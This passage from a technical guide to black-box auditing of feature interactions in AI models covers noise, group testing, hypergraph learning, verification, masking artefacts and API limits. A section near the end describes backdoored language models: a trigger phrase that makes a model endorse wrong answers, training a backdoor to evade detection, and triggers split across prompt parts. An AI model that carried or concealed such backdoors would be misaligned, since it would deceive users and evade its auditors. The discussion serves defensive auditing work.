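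## When replies are noisy or only yes or no

Most of the guarantees so far assume exact replies. In practice, an auditor who sends the same mask twice may get two different numbers, and other errors stay the same however often the auditor repeats the query. There are four common sources of error:

- Sampling. If the model returns only text, the auditor has to estimate a probability by asking many times and counting the answers.
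- Changing back ends. The same model can run on different hardware or in batches of different sizes, which changes the last digits of its outputs. The provider may also replace the model during the audit.
- Rounding. The API may return only a few digits.
- Small coefficients. A real model has many coefficients that are too small to report. Their sum varies from mask to mask, which looks like noise to an auditor who is searching for the large ones.

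Repeating a query and averaging the replies reduces sampling error effectively. If each reply has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the average of r replies has an error of σ/√r, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. Suppose the model gives a particular answer 30% of the time. A single sample, counted as 1 or 0, has a standard deviation of 0.46. The average of 100 samples has an error of 0.046, and reducing that to 0.01 takes 2,100 samples.

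Repeating a query doesn't reduce the error from small coefficients, because the same mask always includes the same ones. Using new masks does, because the small coefficients then partly average out. Rounding errors also repeat exactly, unless random noise is larger than the rounding step. In that case, averaging many replies can recover digits that the API leaves out. A change of back end can shift every later reply. An auditor can guard against this by sending the masks in random order and repeating the full input from time to time.

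### Noise in AND and parity coefficients

The formula for the AND coefficient of d features adds and subtracts 2ᵈ replies, so their errors accumulate to 2^(d/2) × σ, which is 2.8σ for a triple and 32σ for a set of ten. To reduce the error to σ, the auditor has to send each of the 2ᵈ masks 2ᵈ times. That takes 64 queries for a triple and about a million for a set of ten.

A parity coefficient is an average, so with m masks its error is σ/√m. If the 16 replies in the four-feature example each have an error of 0.5, every parity coefficient has an error of 0.125. The AND coefficient has an error of 1 for a pair and 2 for all four features, so the auditor could easily mistake noise for a four-way interaction.

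This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of parity coefficients, because they are also smaller. The AND coefficient of 5 on features 2 and 3 is five times its error, and the corresponding parity coefficient of 1.25 is ten times its error. The larger advantage is that every reply helps estimate every parity coefficient. With 5,000 random masks, noise contributes an error of 0.014σ to each coefficient. Converting a triple's coefficient back to AND form multiplies this error by 8, giving 0.11σ, if no larger interaction contains the triple. The AND formula would need 5,000 queries to reach this precision for one triple, while the same number of random masks covers all 161,700 triples. This is why Kang and colleagues switched to parity coefficients in SPEX.

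In an adaptive search, one wrong decision can discard a whole bin. Suppose the auditor wants to find all coefficients of at least size a, the noise is normally distributed with σ = a/4, and any bin whose sum is below a/2 is dropped. Each split requires subtracting one noisy number from another, so the error has a standard deviation of at least √2 × σ. The auditor has to send each query about eight times for a 95% chance of getting all 411 splits right in the fully adaptive search for 100 passages. This raises the limit from 412 queries to about 3,300, before counting errors carried over from earlier subtractions. Noise can therefore cancel most of the reduction in queries from searching adaptively.

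### A small error on every mask

Van Doornmalen and colleagues worked out how much noise costs an auditor who wants a surrogate that is accurate on every mask. They assume that the true values lie between −1 and 1, that each reply has an independent error of size σ, and that the surrogate must be within ε of the true value on all 2ⁿ masks. For a fixed chance of failure, the number of queries grows as follows:

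| Functions | Exact replies | Noisy replies |
|---|---|---|
| At most s parity coefficients, with s no larger than n | sn, up to logarithmic factors | ns² × σ²/ε² |
| All functions of order at most d | nᵈ | n^(d+1) × σ²/ε² |

With n = 100, s = 20 and σ = ε, the first row gives on the order of 40,000 queries with noise and 2,000 without. For all functions of order up to 3, noise raises the exact count of 166,751 queries to about 17 million.

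These figures leave out constants, and the rates in the table are exact only if σ is above some fixed level. For small σ, the 40,000 is the scale of a lower bound. The upper bound has σ² + 1 in place of σ², so with σ = ε = 0.1 it is about a hundred times higher. Van Doornmalen and colleagues suggest that their estimator causes this gap.

The extra factor of s arises because many tiny coefficients can add up. In the hardest functions, about s features each interact with an unknown set of the others, and every coefficient is roughly ε/s. Missing one coefficient hardly matters, but on some mask the missing terms all have the same sign, so an auditor who misses a large share of them exceeds the allowed error there. Identifying each unknown set takes about n bits, and one reply gives about (ε/s)²/σ² bits about each set, so the auditor needs about ns²σ²/ε² replies. With n = 100, σ = ε and s = 20,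 a reply gives about 1/400 of a bit about each set, so the auditor needs about 40,000 replies.

For functions limited only by their order, the extra factor of n comes from the number of masks. The error on the worst of 2ⁿ masks is about √n times the typical error, and reducing an error by a factor of √n takes n times as many queries.

Both lower bounds also hold for adaptive designs, because no choice of mask makes a reply much more informative about a tiny coefficient. Fixed designs reach the same rates. Van Doornmalen and colleagues use uniformly random masks for sparse functions, and a fixed, well-spread set of masks with ordinary regression for low-order functions. With this goal and this much noise, choosing masks in response to earlier replies can therefore reduce the number of queries by at most a constant factor. Van Doornmalen and colleagues leave open whether it helps for other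 natural classes of functions.

The sparse result covers the number of queries but not the computing time. The estimator averages the replies separately for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets and keeps the s largest averages, which no computer can do for n = 100.

Noise adds far fewer queries when the coefficients are larger. Li, Bradley and colleagues (2015), in *SPRIGHT*, prove that O(sn) noisy replies are enough to find all the parity coefficients, the same growth rate as for exact replies. They assume that the sets are chosen at random from all possible sets, that all coefficients have the same size, and that the variance of the true values is a constant multiple of the noise variance. Each coefficient is then about σ/√s instead of σ/s. For s = 20, that is 0.22σ instead of 0.05σ, and the information argument gives 2,000 queries instead of 40,000. The size of the smallest coefficient that matters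 therefore affects the number of queries more than the noise level alone.

An auditor who wants only a small average error avoids most of the extra masks that noise would otherwise require. In the averaging method of Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the number of masks by 1 + σ². In the earlier example with 100 features and order 3, noise with σ = 0.1 raises the number from 3,143 to 3,175. Even if σ = 1, the size of the largest possible reply, the number only doubles.

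The theorems also don't cover functions that are both sparse and low-order, which is the usual assumption in an audit. The hardest sparse functions have interactions among dozens of features. If 20 features each interact with at most two of the other 80, each unknown set has only 3,241 possibilities, and identifying it takes about 12 bits. The same argument then gives a scale of about 4,700 queries instead of 40,000. This is only a lower bound, but it suggests that limiting the order helps with noisy replies too.

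### Group tests with errors

In a group test, noise leads to wrong yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an interaction changes the output by 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.41, and the auditor counts any change above 0.5 as positive. About 11% of the decisions will then be wrong. If ρ is this error rate, Shannon's theory of noisy channels limits the information in one test to

1 + ρ log₂ ρ + (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

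For ρ = 0.11, each reply gives at most half a bit of information, so the minimum number of tests doubles. Finding 10 features among 1,000 takes at least about 156 tests instead of 78.

Sending every test four times and averaging the replies would lower the error rate to about 0.7%, but each bit of information would take at least 4.3 queries instead of 2. In principle, sending more pools and letting the decoder handle the errors takes fewer queries than repeating each test.

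An auditor who wants exactly the right list cannot avoid some repetition. Scarlett proves that finding k features with noisy tests requires at least on the order of k log k queries, even with an adaptive design. When k is a large enough share of n, this is more than the information limit alone would require. In the second round of Scarlett's two-round design, the auditor tests each flagged feature several times and takes a majority vote. With 10 flagged features and an error rate of 11%, five tests per feature leave an 11% chance of misjudging at least one feature, and seven reduce that chance to 4%.

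In *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing*, Chen and Scarlett (2024) found the exact number of tests that fixed designs need as n grows, for two common ways of drawing random pools. The decoder that reaches these thresholds is impractical because it compares every possible set of k features, and the practical methods they know of all need more tests for their guarantees. Adaptive designs still need significantly fewer tests when k is a relatively large power of n. If the auditor accepts a small share of wrong features, the problem becomes much simpler, and only the information limit determines how many tests are needed. *Group Testing* covers mostly sparse cases, but *Noisy Linear Group Testing* (2024) gives exact thresholds for both fixed and adaptive designs when a constant share of the items is sought.

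These results assume that errors are independent across tests. Errors caused by small coefficients are not independent, because the same mask leads to the same wrong decision every time. An auditor rechecking a feature should therefore hide it with different irrelevant features each time, so that the small coefficients involved vary.

### Labels and hidden hypergraphs

Some systems return only a label. For example, a filter might block a message if it contains all the words of at least one forbidden combination. From each masked query, the auditor learns only whether at least one combination is still complete. The auditor is looking for a hidden hypergraph whose edges are the forbidden combinations. In *Learning a Hidden Hypergraph*, Angluin and Chen (2006) describe the same problem in chemistry, where an experimenter mixes chemicals in a test tube and sees a reaction if at least one reactive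 group is present.

Many labels don't work this way. Often the model computes a score and returns "yes" if the score is above a threshold. For the four-feature function f(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂x₃ − 3x₁x₄, the label depends heavily on where the threshold is:

| Threshold | Masks that return "yes" | Hypergraph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0110, 0111, 1000, 1010, 1100, 1110, 1111 | None fits |
| 3 | 0110, 0111, 1110, 1111 | One edge, {2, 3} |
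| 6 | 1110 | None fits |

In a hypergraph, showing more features can never turn a "yes" into a "no". Feature 4 has a negative effect when feature 1 is present, so with a threshold of 0 the model returns "yes" to 1000 and "no" to 1001, which no hypergraph can fit. With a threshold of 3, a hypergraph fits perfectly, but the other two coefficients can't be detected from the labels.

Even if every coefficient is positive, the edges may not be interactions in the score. Suppose ten features each add 1 to the score, with no interactions, and the label is "yes" when the score reaches 5. Each of the 252 sets of five features is then an edge, but these edges are interactions only in the label.

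The label also hides any edge that contains a smaller edge. If feature 1 alone triggers a "yes", no query can reveal whether {1, 4} is also an edge. Angluin and Chen therefore assume that no edge contains another. Nested interactions seem common in real models, so an auditor who sees only labels may miss many of the larger ones.

### Finding one edge

If a hypergraph fits, finding a first edge is easy. Angluin and Chen use a binary search that works even if there are many edges. The following example has eight features and two edges, {2, 3} and {5, 8}.

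| Features shown | Reply | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Yes | There is at least one edge |
| 5–8 | Yes | There is an edge among 5–8, so leave 1–4 hidden |
| 7, 8 | No | Every edge among 5–8 contains 5 or 6 |
| 6, 7, 8 | No | Every edge among 5–8 contains 5 |
| 5 | No | Feature 5 is not an edge by itself |
| 5, 8 | Yes | {5, 8} is an edge |

Feature 8 cannot be an edge by itself, because the reply to the query with 7 and 8 was "no". Finding each member takes about log₂ n queries, so finding an edge with d members takes about d log₂ n queries, or 20 for an edge of three passages among 100.

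Finding the remaining edges is harder, because any mask that shows a complete known edge returns "yes" whether or not it also contains a new one. The auditor has to hide at least one feature of every known edge while showing all the features of the unknown edge. To be sure no edges remain, the auditor needs "no" replies that rule out every other possible edge. In a small example from Angluin and Chen with six features and three edges of three features each, six masks showing four features each are enough to rule out the other 17 triples. With edges of different sizes, the auditor may need far more masks.

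### Interactions that hide others

Angluin and Chen (2004), in *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge*, had already proved that finding s edges of up to d features can take

Ω((2s/d)^(d/2))

yes-or-no queries. The table compares this with the s d log₂(n/d) scale of the adaptive search with additive replies, for s = 100 and n = 1,000. Both columns leave out constants.

| Largest edge, d | Yes-or-no replies, lower bound | Additive replies |
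|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 37,000 | 4,400 |
| 8 | 391,000 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 3,200,000 | 6,600 |

Counting the possible hypergraphs gives a lower bound of only about 7,300 yes-or-no replies for d = 10. This bound is far too low because nearly every mask returns "yes" in the hardest cases.

The proof uses pairs to hide one large edge. In an example with 50 features in ten groups of five, every pair within a group is an edge, which makes 100 pairs. One more edge contains ten features, one from each group. Any mask that shows two features from the same group returns "yes" because of the pair. A useful mask can therefore show at most one feature per group, and it returns "yes" only if it shows all ten features of the large edge. There are 5¹⁰ possible large edges, or almost 10 million, and a "no" rules out only one of them, so choosing queries adaptively doesn't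 help.

With numerical replies, the auditor can find the same edge by subtracting the known coefficients of the pairs from each reply, which leaves either the coefficient of the large edge or zero. Repeatedly halving the five candidates in each group takes at most three queries per group, so 30 queries are enough.

In the worst case, the bound is close to the number of queries needed. Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang (2022), in *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs*, cite a randomised method that almost matches it when s is at least d. But the worst case requires large edges. For 20 edges of up to three passages, the formula gives 49, well below the counting bound of 286, so hiding is not the main obstacle in such an audit.

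Hiding on this scale also requires edges of very different sizes. Angluin and Chen showed in 2006 that if all the edges have the same size, the number of queries grows in proportion to s, apart from logarithmic factors. If the sizes differ by at most Δ, it grows as s^(1 + Δ/2). However, their bound for equal sizes also includes a factor of 2^(4d), which is 4,096 for triples and about a trillion for edges of ten features, so it is too large to help an auditor plan the number of queries when edges are large.

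### Cases that need fewer queries

*On Multistage Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) shows that if s and d stay fixed while n grows, an adaptive auditor needs only about s d log₂ n yes-or-no queries, which matches the counting bound. For 20 triples among 100 passages, this is about 400. But the formula leaves out queries whose number doesn't depend on n, and here those make up most of the total. To look for a new triple, the method tries every way of hiding one member of each known triple. With 19 triples already found that share no passages, there are 3¹⁹ ways to do this, more than a billion. An auditor could pick the hidden members at random instead. If the missing triple shares just one passage with the known triples, two thirds of the random choices leave it intact.

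D'yachkov and colleagues also prove that two rounds are enough for almost all hypergraphs with fixed s and d. In the first round, the auditor divides the features at random into s parts, hoping that each part contains exactly one edge. In the second round, the auditor searches all the parts in parallel. For 20 triples, a random division succeeds with probability about 2 in 10⁶⁰, so the model would need astronomically many features before the number of queries in the first round became negligible.

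A single round that works for every hypergraph takes many more queries. For fixed d, the number grows roughly as s^(d + 1), up to a logarithmic factor, times log n. With s = 20 and d = 3, s^(d + 1) alone is 160,000, close to the 166,750 queries needed to show every set of up to three passages separately.

Random hypergraphs are much easier. *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025) assumes that every edge has the same number of features and that each possible edge is present with the same small probability. A single batch of O(s log n) yes-or-no queries is then enough, where s is the expected number of edges. The simplest decoder rules out every set of features that were all shown in a query answered "no".

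To find 20 random triples among 100 passages, the auditor might show each passage with probability 37%. If overlaps between edges are ignored, each mask then has about a 1.8% chance of ruling out a given wrong triple, and about 800 masks give a 95% chance of ruling out every wrong triple. Overlaps raise the number of masks somewhat. The total is not far above the counting bound, but the assumptions exclude the mixture of small and large edges that makes the general problem hard.

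The decoder must check every triple, which is nearly instant for 100 passages but slow for many thousands of features. Pham and Ta (2026), in *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs*, speed up decoding for sparse hypergraphs, while the number of queries still grows at the same rate. Their decoder first rules out combinations of large blocks of features, then splits the remaining blocks into thirds and repeats.

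Edges that share no features are also easy to find, whatever their sizes. After finding one, the auditor can hide all its members without affecting the others and then search again. For 20 separate triples among 100 passages, this takes about 500 queries, nearly all in sequence. Balkanski and colleagues reduce the number of rounds to O(log³ n) with O(n log⁵ n) queries. They also prove that no method using polynomially many queries can finish in a small fixed number of rounds.

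One method looks for masks that show exactly one complete edge. In such a mask, the edge's members are the features whose removal changes the reply to "no". The same idea works in a single batch if each feature belongs to at most Δ edges and the largest edge is at most ρ times the size of the smallest. This takes O((2n)^(ρΔ + 1) log² n) queries. Even with edges of equal size and at most two edges per feature, the (2n)³ factor alone is 8 million for 100 passages. For small edges, showing every possible set separately would take fewer queries.

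An auditor who only wants to predict the label on most masks does not need to search for edges. If the auditor records "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, the label is a bounded function with its own parity coefficients. The auditor can use the 3,143 random masks from the earlier calculation to estimate all of these coefficients up to order 3 to within 0.1, even if the model's label varies at random from call to call. The coefficients describe the label and not the score behind it, so a surrogate built from them can miss an edge completely. In the example with 50 features, the ten-feature edge changes the label on only one of the 2⁵⁰ masks.

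## Checking the result and what it can rule out

A search can return a convincing list of interactions that is wrong or incomplete. The auditor can test the list with further queries, and most tests need few queries compared with the search.

### Fresh masks

The usual first check is to compute R² on masks not used in the fit. Butler and colleagues used 1,000 such masks for each input. If R² is about 0.9 and the errors are roughly normally distributed, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.01 with 1,000 masks and about 0.03 with 200.

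A surrogate with a good score can still make large errors on rare masks. If each mask includes each feature with probability one half, only one mask in 1,024 includes all ten features of an order-10 AND. A test batch of 1,000 masks has a 38% chance of containing no such mask, in which case the measured R² is the same whether or not the surrogate models the interaction.

Every AND interaction is active on the full input, so the auditor should compare the surrogate's prediction there with the model's output. This needs no extra query, because the auditor already has that output. In the earlier example with a ten-feature interaction, the comparison would reveal the miss despite an R² of 0.98. It also helps to draw some test masks close to the full input. If these masks include each feature with probability 90%, about 70 out of 200 will include all ten members of the interaction. The auditor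 should report the error on these masks separately, along with the largest single errors.

### Direct confirmation

The auditor can check a reported AND coefficient by measuring it from its definition, using one mask for each subset of its features. A triple needs eight masks, so 20 triples take at most 160 queries, or 141 if the auditor sends the empty mask only once. This exposes some errors that a good average fit hides, such as the pair coefficients that Faith-Banzhaf reports for 6x₁x₂x₃.

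Since these masks hide at least 97 of the 100 passages, it is worth repeating the measurement with all the other passages on show. The same sum then gives the coefficient of the set plus the coefficients of all larger sets that contain it. For the pair {1, 4} in the four-feature example, this is

f(1111) − f(0111) − f(1110) + f(0110) = 4 − 5 − 7 + 5 = −3

which matches the coefficient, because no larger interaction contains this pair. For 6x₁x₂x₃, the pair {1, 2} gets 0 with feature 3 hidden and 6 with it shown. A gap between the two measurements points either to a larger interaction or to odd behaviour on nearly empty inputs. The second measurement takes at most another 140 queries.

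Direct measurement can't tell whether an interaction comes from the model's underlying score or from rounding. Suppose two passages each add 0.3 to a score of 0, and the API rounds the score to a whole number. The API returns 0 for either passage alone and 1 for both together, so the auditor measures an interaction of 1 that the unrounded score doesn't have.

A further check is whether hiding a reported set changes the output more than hiding a random set of the same size. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) used this comparison to test which steps in a model's written reasoning affected its answer, in 120 combinations of model, task and measure. A standard test based only on the size of the change gave a different result in 53 of them. In 49 of those 53, the standard test was positive and the comparison with random steps wasn't, because removing almost anything degrades the output.

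To check 20 reported triples, the auditor needs 20 queries for those triples and can use the same random triples for all of them. With 50 random triples, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%. To keep the chance of any false confirmation among the 20 below 5%, the auditor needs 399 random triples.

### Repeating the search

The check that takes the most queries is to repeat the whole search with new masks, which doubles the total. Suppose the first run lists 20 interactions, the second lists 18, and 15 appear on both lists. The second run found three quarters of the first list, so if the two runs miss interactions independently, there are about 18/0.75 = 24 in total. Together the lists contain 23, so both runs missed about one. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. For interactions, the estimate is usually too low, because those hard to find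 in one run are also hard to find in the next.

The auditor should make both runs close together in time. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated a set of sentence-removal tests on hosted models. Gemini's outputs were identical in all five repeats, but they correlated at only 0.925 with outputs from a run about two months earlier, because the hosted model had changed.

### Planting known interactions

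None of these checks measures how many interactions the search misses. To estimate that, the auditor can plant known interactions and count how many the search finds. The auditor can do this without further queries by adding a term such as 2x₁₂x₄₀x₇₇ to the recorded replies, rerunning the fitting procedure and checking whether {12, 40, 77} appears on the list. Repeating this with progressively smaller coefficients shows the size at which the method starts to fail. If the method finds all 20 planted interactions of one kind, the auditor can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of interactions of that kind.

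The recorded replies can also show how many false interactions the search reports. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal et al., 2026) takes the predictions of a model without interactions, randomly flips the sign of each prediction error, and adds the errors back to the predictions. This preserves the individual effects and the size of the noise but destroys the interactions, so any interaction the search then reports is false.

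Rahul and colleagues studied how language models judge people with several identities at once, such as a particular religion and gender. Three models rated 10,000 invented Indian personas, and the researchers used the ratings to build 150 datasets with no interactions. Many audits report an interaction when a combination has a larger effect than each of its parts alone. This criterion flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs in each dataset, all wrongly, while comparing each pair's effect with the sum of its parts' effects flagged only 0.09. When the researchers planted real interactions, the comparison with the sum found 84% of them, and the usual criterion found 32%, even after they corrected its statistical test.

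The same mistake is easy to make with masks. Hiding two passages together may change the output more than hiding either one just because their separate effects add up.

The results were worse when Rahul and colleagues rounded the answers to four- or five-point scales. Their method then reported at least one interaction in 20% of the datasets with no planted interactions, and the published alternatives did so in at least 73%. Rounding had created some real interactions on the answer scale, as in the example with two passages.

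Planting an interaction in the recorded replies tests the search but not the masking. To test the masking, the auditor needs a model with a known interaction. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small models with known formulas, including one where a categorical feature switches the weight of another feature. An auditor could also train an open language model to react only when three phrases appear together, but the model might learn a slightly different rule, such as reacting to two of the three. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs each test on both the true function and a model fitted to data from it, because fitting can introduce interactions that the true function lacks.

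### The chance of missing an interaction

If each mask shows each feature with probability p, it shows all members of an order-d interaction with probability pᵈ. The chance that m masks all fail to do so is

(1 − pᵈ)ᵐ

For p = 1/2, about 3 × 2ᵈ masks reduce this chance to 5%. Showing more of the input lowers the number dramatically:

| Order d | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 6 | 3 |
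| 5 | 95 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 3,067 | 52 | 7 |
| 20 | 3.1 million | 944 | 24 |

These numbers apply to one particular interaction. With 113 half-masks, the auditor has at least a 95% chance of showing every one of the 161,700 triples among 100 passages at least once. For the same chance of showing every set of ten passages, the auditor needs about 34,000 half-masks, or 79 masks with p = 0.9.

To identify an interaction, an auditor must show all its members together, but this is far from enough because the full input does the same for every interaction. The auditor also needs masks that hide just one member and show the rest. For d = 10, these are most common at p = 0.9, where 3.9% of masks hide a given member and show the other nine. But masks that show most of the input work poorly for duplicated passages because they rarely hide all the copies at once. An auditor who doesn't know what to expect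 should therefore use several values of p, including low ones.

### Certifying that nothing is there

Sometimes the auditor wants to show that a model never does something. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, prove that a deterministic auditor who knows nothing except the replies has to query all N points of a finite domain to certify that a function is zero everywhere. A random sample of B points misses all w nonzero points with probability

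C(N − w, B) / C(N, B)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

They also tested this on two Qwen3 models. They planted invented 16-character secrets in the models, trained them to refuse requests for the secrets, and then tried all 4,096 prompts from a template on each of 48 combinations of secret and model version. Thirty combinations leaked the secret on at least one prompt. A random sample of 256 prompts would have found no leak in an average of 41% of those 30. When only one prompt leaks, the auditor must try 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

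Using earlier replies to choose prompts didn't solve the problem. Feng and Stiller tried a rule that favoured parts of the template that had already produced leaks. With 256 prompts, it typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice, but it still missed 43% of the leaking combinations completely. Until the first leak was found, earlier replies gave no useful information for choosing the next prompt.

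The order and grouping of queries can also affect the results. Running the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time changed 342 individual results and the verdict on one of the 48 combinations.

An input with 12 features also has exactly 4,096 masks, so the same figures apply to it. If 256 random masks show no effect, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 46 of the 4,096 masks have one. For 100 passages, a complete check is impossible, but a random sample still limits how common errors can be. If 1,000 fresh half-masks show no error above the auditor's tolerance, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of all masks have such an error. A missed AND of order 8 with a large coefficient would affect 0.39% of masks, so the auditor can rule it out unless other missed terms cancel it. One of order 9 would affect only 0.20%, so it remains possible.

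An auditor needs stronger assumptions to certify more about the model. For example, if replies are exact and there are no interactions above order 3, the 166,751 queries of a brute-force search are enough to determine which interactions the model has.

### Masking artefacts

Every check that uses masks measures how the model responds to masked inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) points out that masking can only replace a feature, not remove it, so each output reflects both the remaining content and the filler.

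In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe an image model that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its prediction to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. They measured how far masking shifts the overall mix of predicted classes on eight medical datasets of images, tables and text (exam questions for Llama-3.1-8B), hiding from none to more than 90% of the features. They report that the bias depends strongly on the share of features hidden.

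This kind of drift can create thousands of false interactions. Suppose hiding k of 100 passages lowers the output by k²/10,000, whichever passages they are. Each of the 4,950 pairs then has an AND coefficient of −0.0002. Each coefficient is negligible, but they sum to about −1, and the function is no longer sparse. The auditor can check for drift without extra queries by plotting the replies against the number of hidden passages, as long as the masks vary in size.

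Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by fitting a simple linear correction to the model's outputs, with a separate correction for each proportion of features hidden. This often worked at least as well as retraining the model. Fitting the correction requires the model's scores for every class on many masked and unmasked inputs, and some APIs don't provide those scores. The correction also pulls the outputs for masked inputs towards the original predictions, so it might remove part of a real effect.

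Basu and Chakraborty measured how much a verdict depends on the masking method. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from each of four text datasets. For every example, they kept the 20% of the text that received the most attention inside the model, and either deleted the rest or replaced it with words from other examples. They then checked how often the kept text preserved the prediction better than 50 random selections of equal size.

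| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, logical inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, logical inference | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Switching methods moved the result across the 55% threshold for a positive verdict in 5 of the 28 combinations. The tests covered single-feature explanations, so the numbers don't apply directly to interactions. But an interaction estimate combines several masked replies, so there is little reason to expect it to be less sensitive to the choice of method.

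A high R² on fresh masks does not rule out artifacts of the masking rule, because the auditor masks the test inputs in the same way as the training inputs. For the same reason, *Mask-Induced Displacement* warns that choosing the filler by its faithfulness score is circular. A better check is to repeat the direct confirmation with a second masking rule, which takes another 141 queries for 20 triples. One candidate is to have a language model fill the gaps with fluent text, which *LIME-LLM* (2026) reports gives more stable explanations than random changes. This adds a second model call for each mask, and the filler may put the hidden information back.

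### Knowledge that masking cannot hide

A passage can support an answer and still have a coefficient near zero, because the model may already know what the passage says. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages in a prompt before and after training. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. They also tried to use the scores to identify which passages the model had seen in training, and the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

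A low score is correct in this case if the auditor wants to know what changes the output, but misleading if the auditor takes it to mean that the passage is irrelevant. The query with all passages hidden helps the auditor avoid this mistake, because a model that still finds the answer is probably getting it from somewhere else.

### Features of the wrong size

How the auditor divides the input also limits what the audit can find. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *CafGa* that single words are inefficient features for long texts and miss meaning that spans several words. Smaller features also raise the order of interactions. Suppose two sentences interact, and the effect depends on four words in each. Using words as features turns this two-way interaction into an eight-way one, and the share of half-masks that show it falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256.

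Large features have the opposite problem, because hiding a whole passage may change nothing if one of its sentences supports the answer and another contradicts it. Neither size is always better. *Tokengeist* compared the two on 20 conversations and found that one attribution method identified more of the true sources with words, while the other two did better with sentences. An auditor can start with passages and then hide the sentences of the reported passages one at a time. With five sentences per passage, this takes at most 300 extra queries for 20 triples, but it won't find a passage whose sentences had effects that cancelled out in the first search.

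### Triggers outside the audited input

Masked versions of an input contain only what was in that input, so they can't show how the model reacts to anything else. They can therefore miss a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer factual questions correctly unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. An auditor who masks an ordinary question to such a model will find nothing unusual, however many queries the audit uses. Guessing the phrase is also infeasible, because four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152 allow about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

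Khilar's own method instead uses the model's weights, which a black-box auditor doesn't have. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but an attacker defeated it by training the model to evade it, without weakening the backdoor.

*LoRAScan* (2026) describes attacks that spread the parts of a trigger across different components of a prompt and act only when all the parts are present. If a trigger has three parts and the audited prompt contains all of them, they form an interaction of order 3, which masking can find. If the prompt contains only two, masking won't reveal the trigger. Masking is therefore much more useful on a prompt that has already caused a failure than on one that looks normal.

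The auditor has to audit a sample of inputs to draw conclusions about the rest. If the audit finds no harmful interaction in 59 randomly chosen prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such prompts contain one that the audit would have detected, assuming the provider treats audit queries like any others. A trigger that appears in one prompt in a million would almost certainly not appear in any of the 59.

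## Fitting an external audit to an API budget

An outside auditor has to work with the outputs, prices and waiting times that a provider offers. In late 2026, some of the strongest models don't return log-probabilities, and the cheapest queries can take a day to come back. For an audit of a single prompt, these limits are usually bigger problems than cost.

### Log-probabilities in current APIs

Most of the designs so far assume that the auditor can measure the probability of the original answer under each mask. OpenAI's older Completions endpoint could score supplied text this way for some models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for two of them, babbage-002 and davinci-002, and its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the old endpoint as unsupported. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current chat endpoint returns log-probabilities only for tokens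 that the model writes, with at most 20 alternatives at each position.

An auditor can get around this by turning the question into multiple choice, with the original answer as one option, and reading the log-probability of that option's letter. If the letter is not among the 20 most likely tokens the API returns, its probability is below 1 in 21. The audit then explains a choice between options, which may depend on different passages than the free-text answer did.

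Only some models return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model of the September 2026 generation, does not. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies, is "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra support that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. An auditor can therefore get log-probabilities from the three that support it only with reasoning switched off, and the same model may use the passages differently when it reasons.

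Through 2025, Anthropic's Claude API returned no log-probabilities, while Google's Gemini API returned them for output tokens on some models. An auditor who runs an open model on rented hardware can compute them for any text.

Hosted models can also change during an audit. GPT-6 Astra has no dated snapshots, so the auditor cannot pin a version. OpenAI has deprecated both the random seed and the fingerprint that helped customers notice changes to the back end. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how they encoded images and advised customers to rerun affected evaluations. An audit that masked image patches both before and after the fix would have mixed replies from two different functions.

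### Prices and waiting times

OpenAI charges these standard prices for prompts of ordinary length:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | With reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | With reasoning off |

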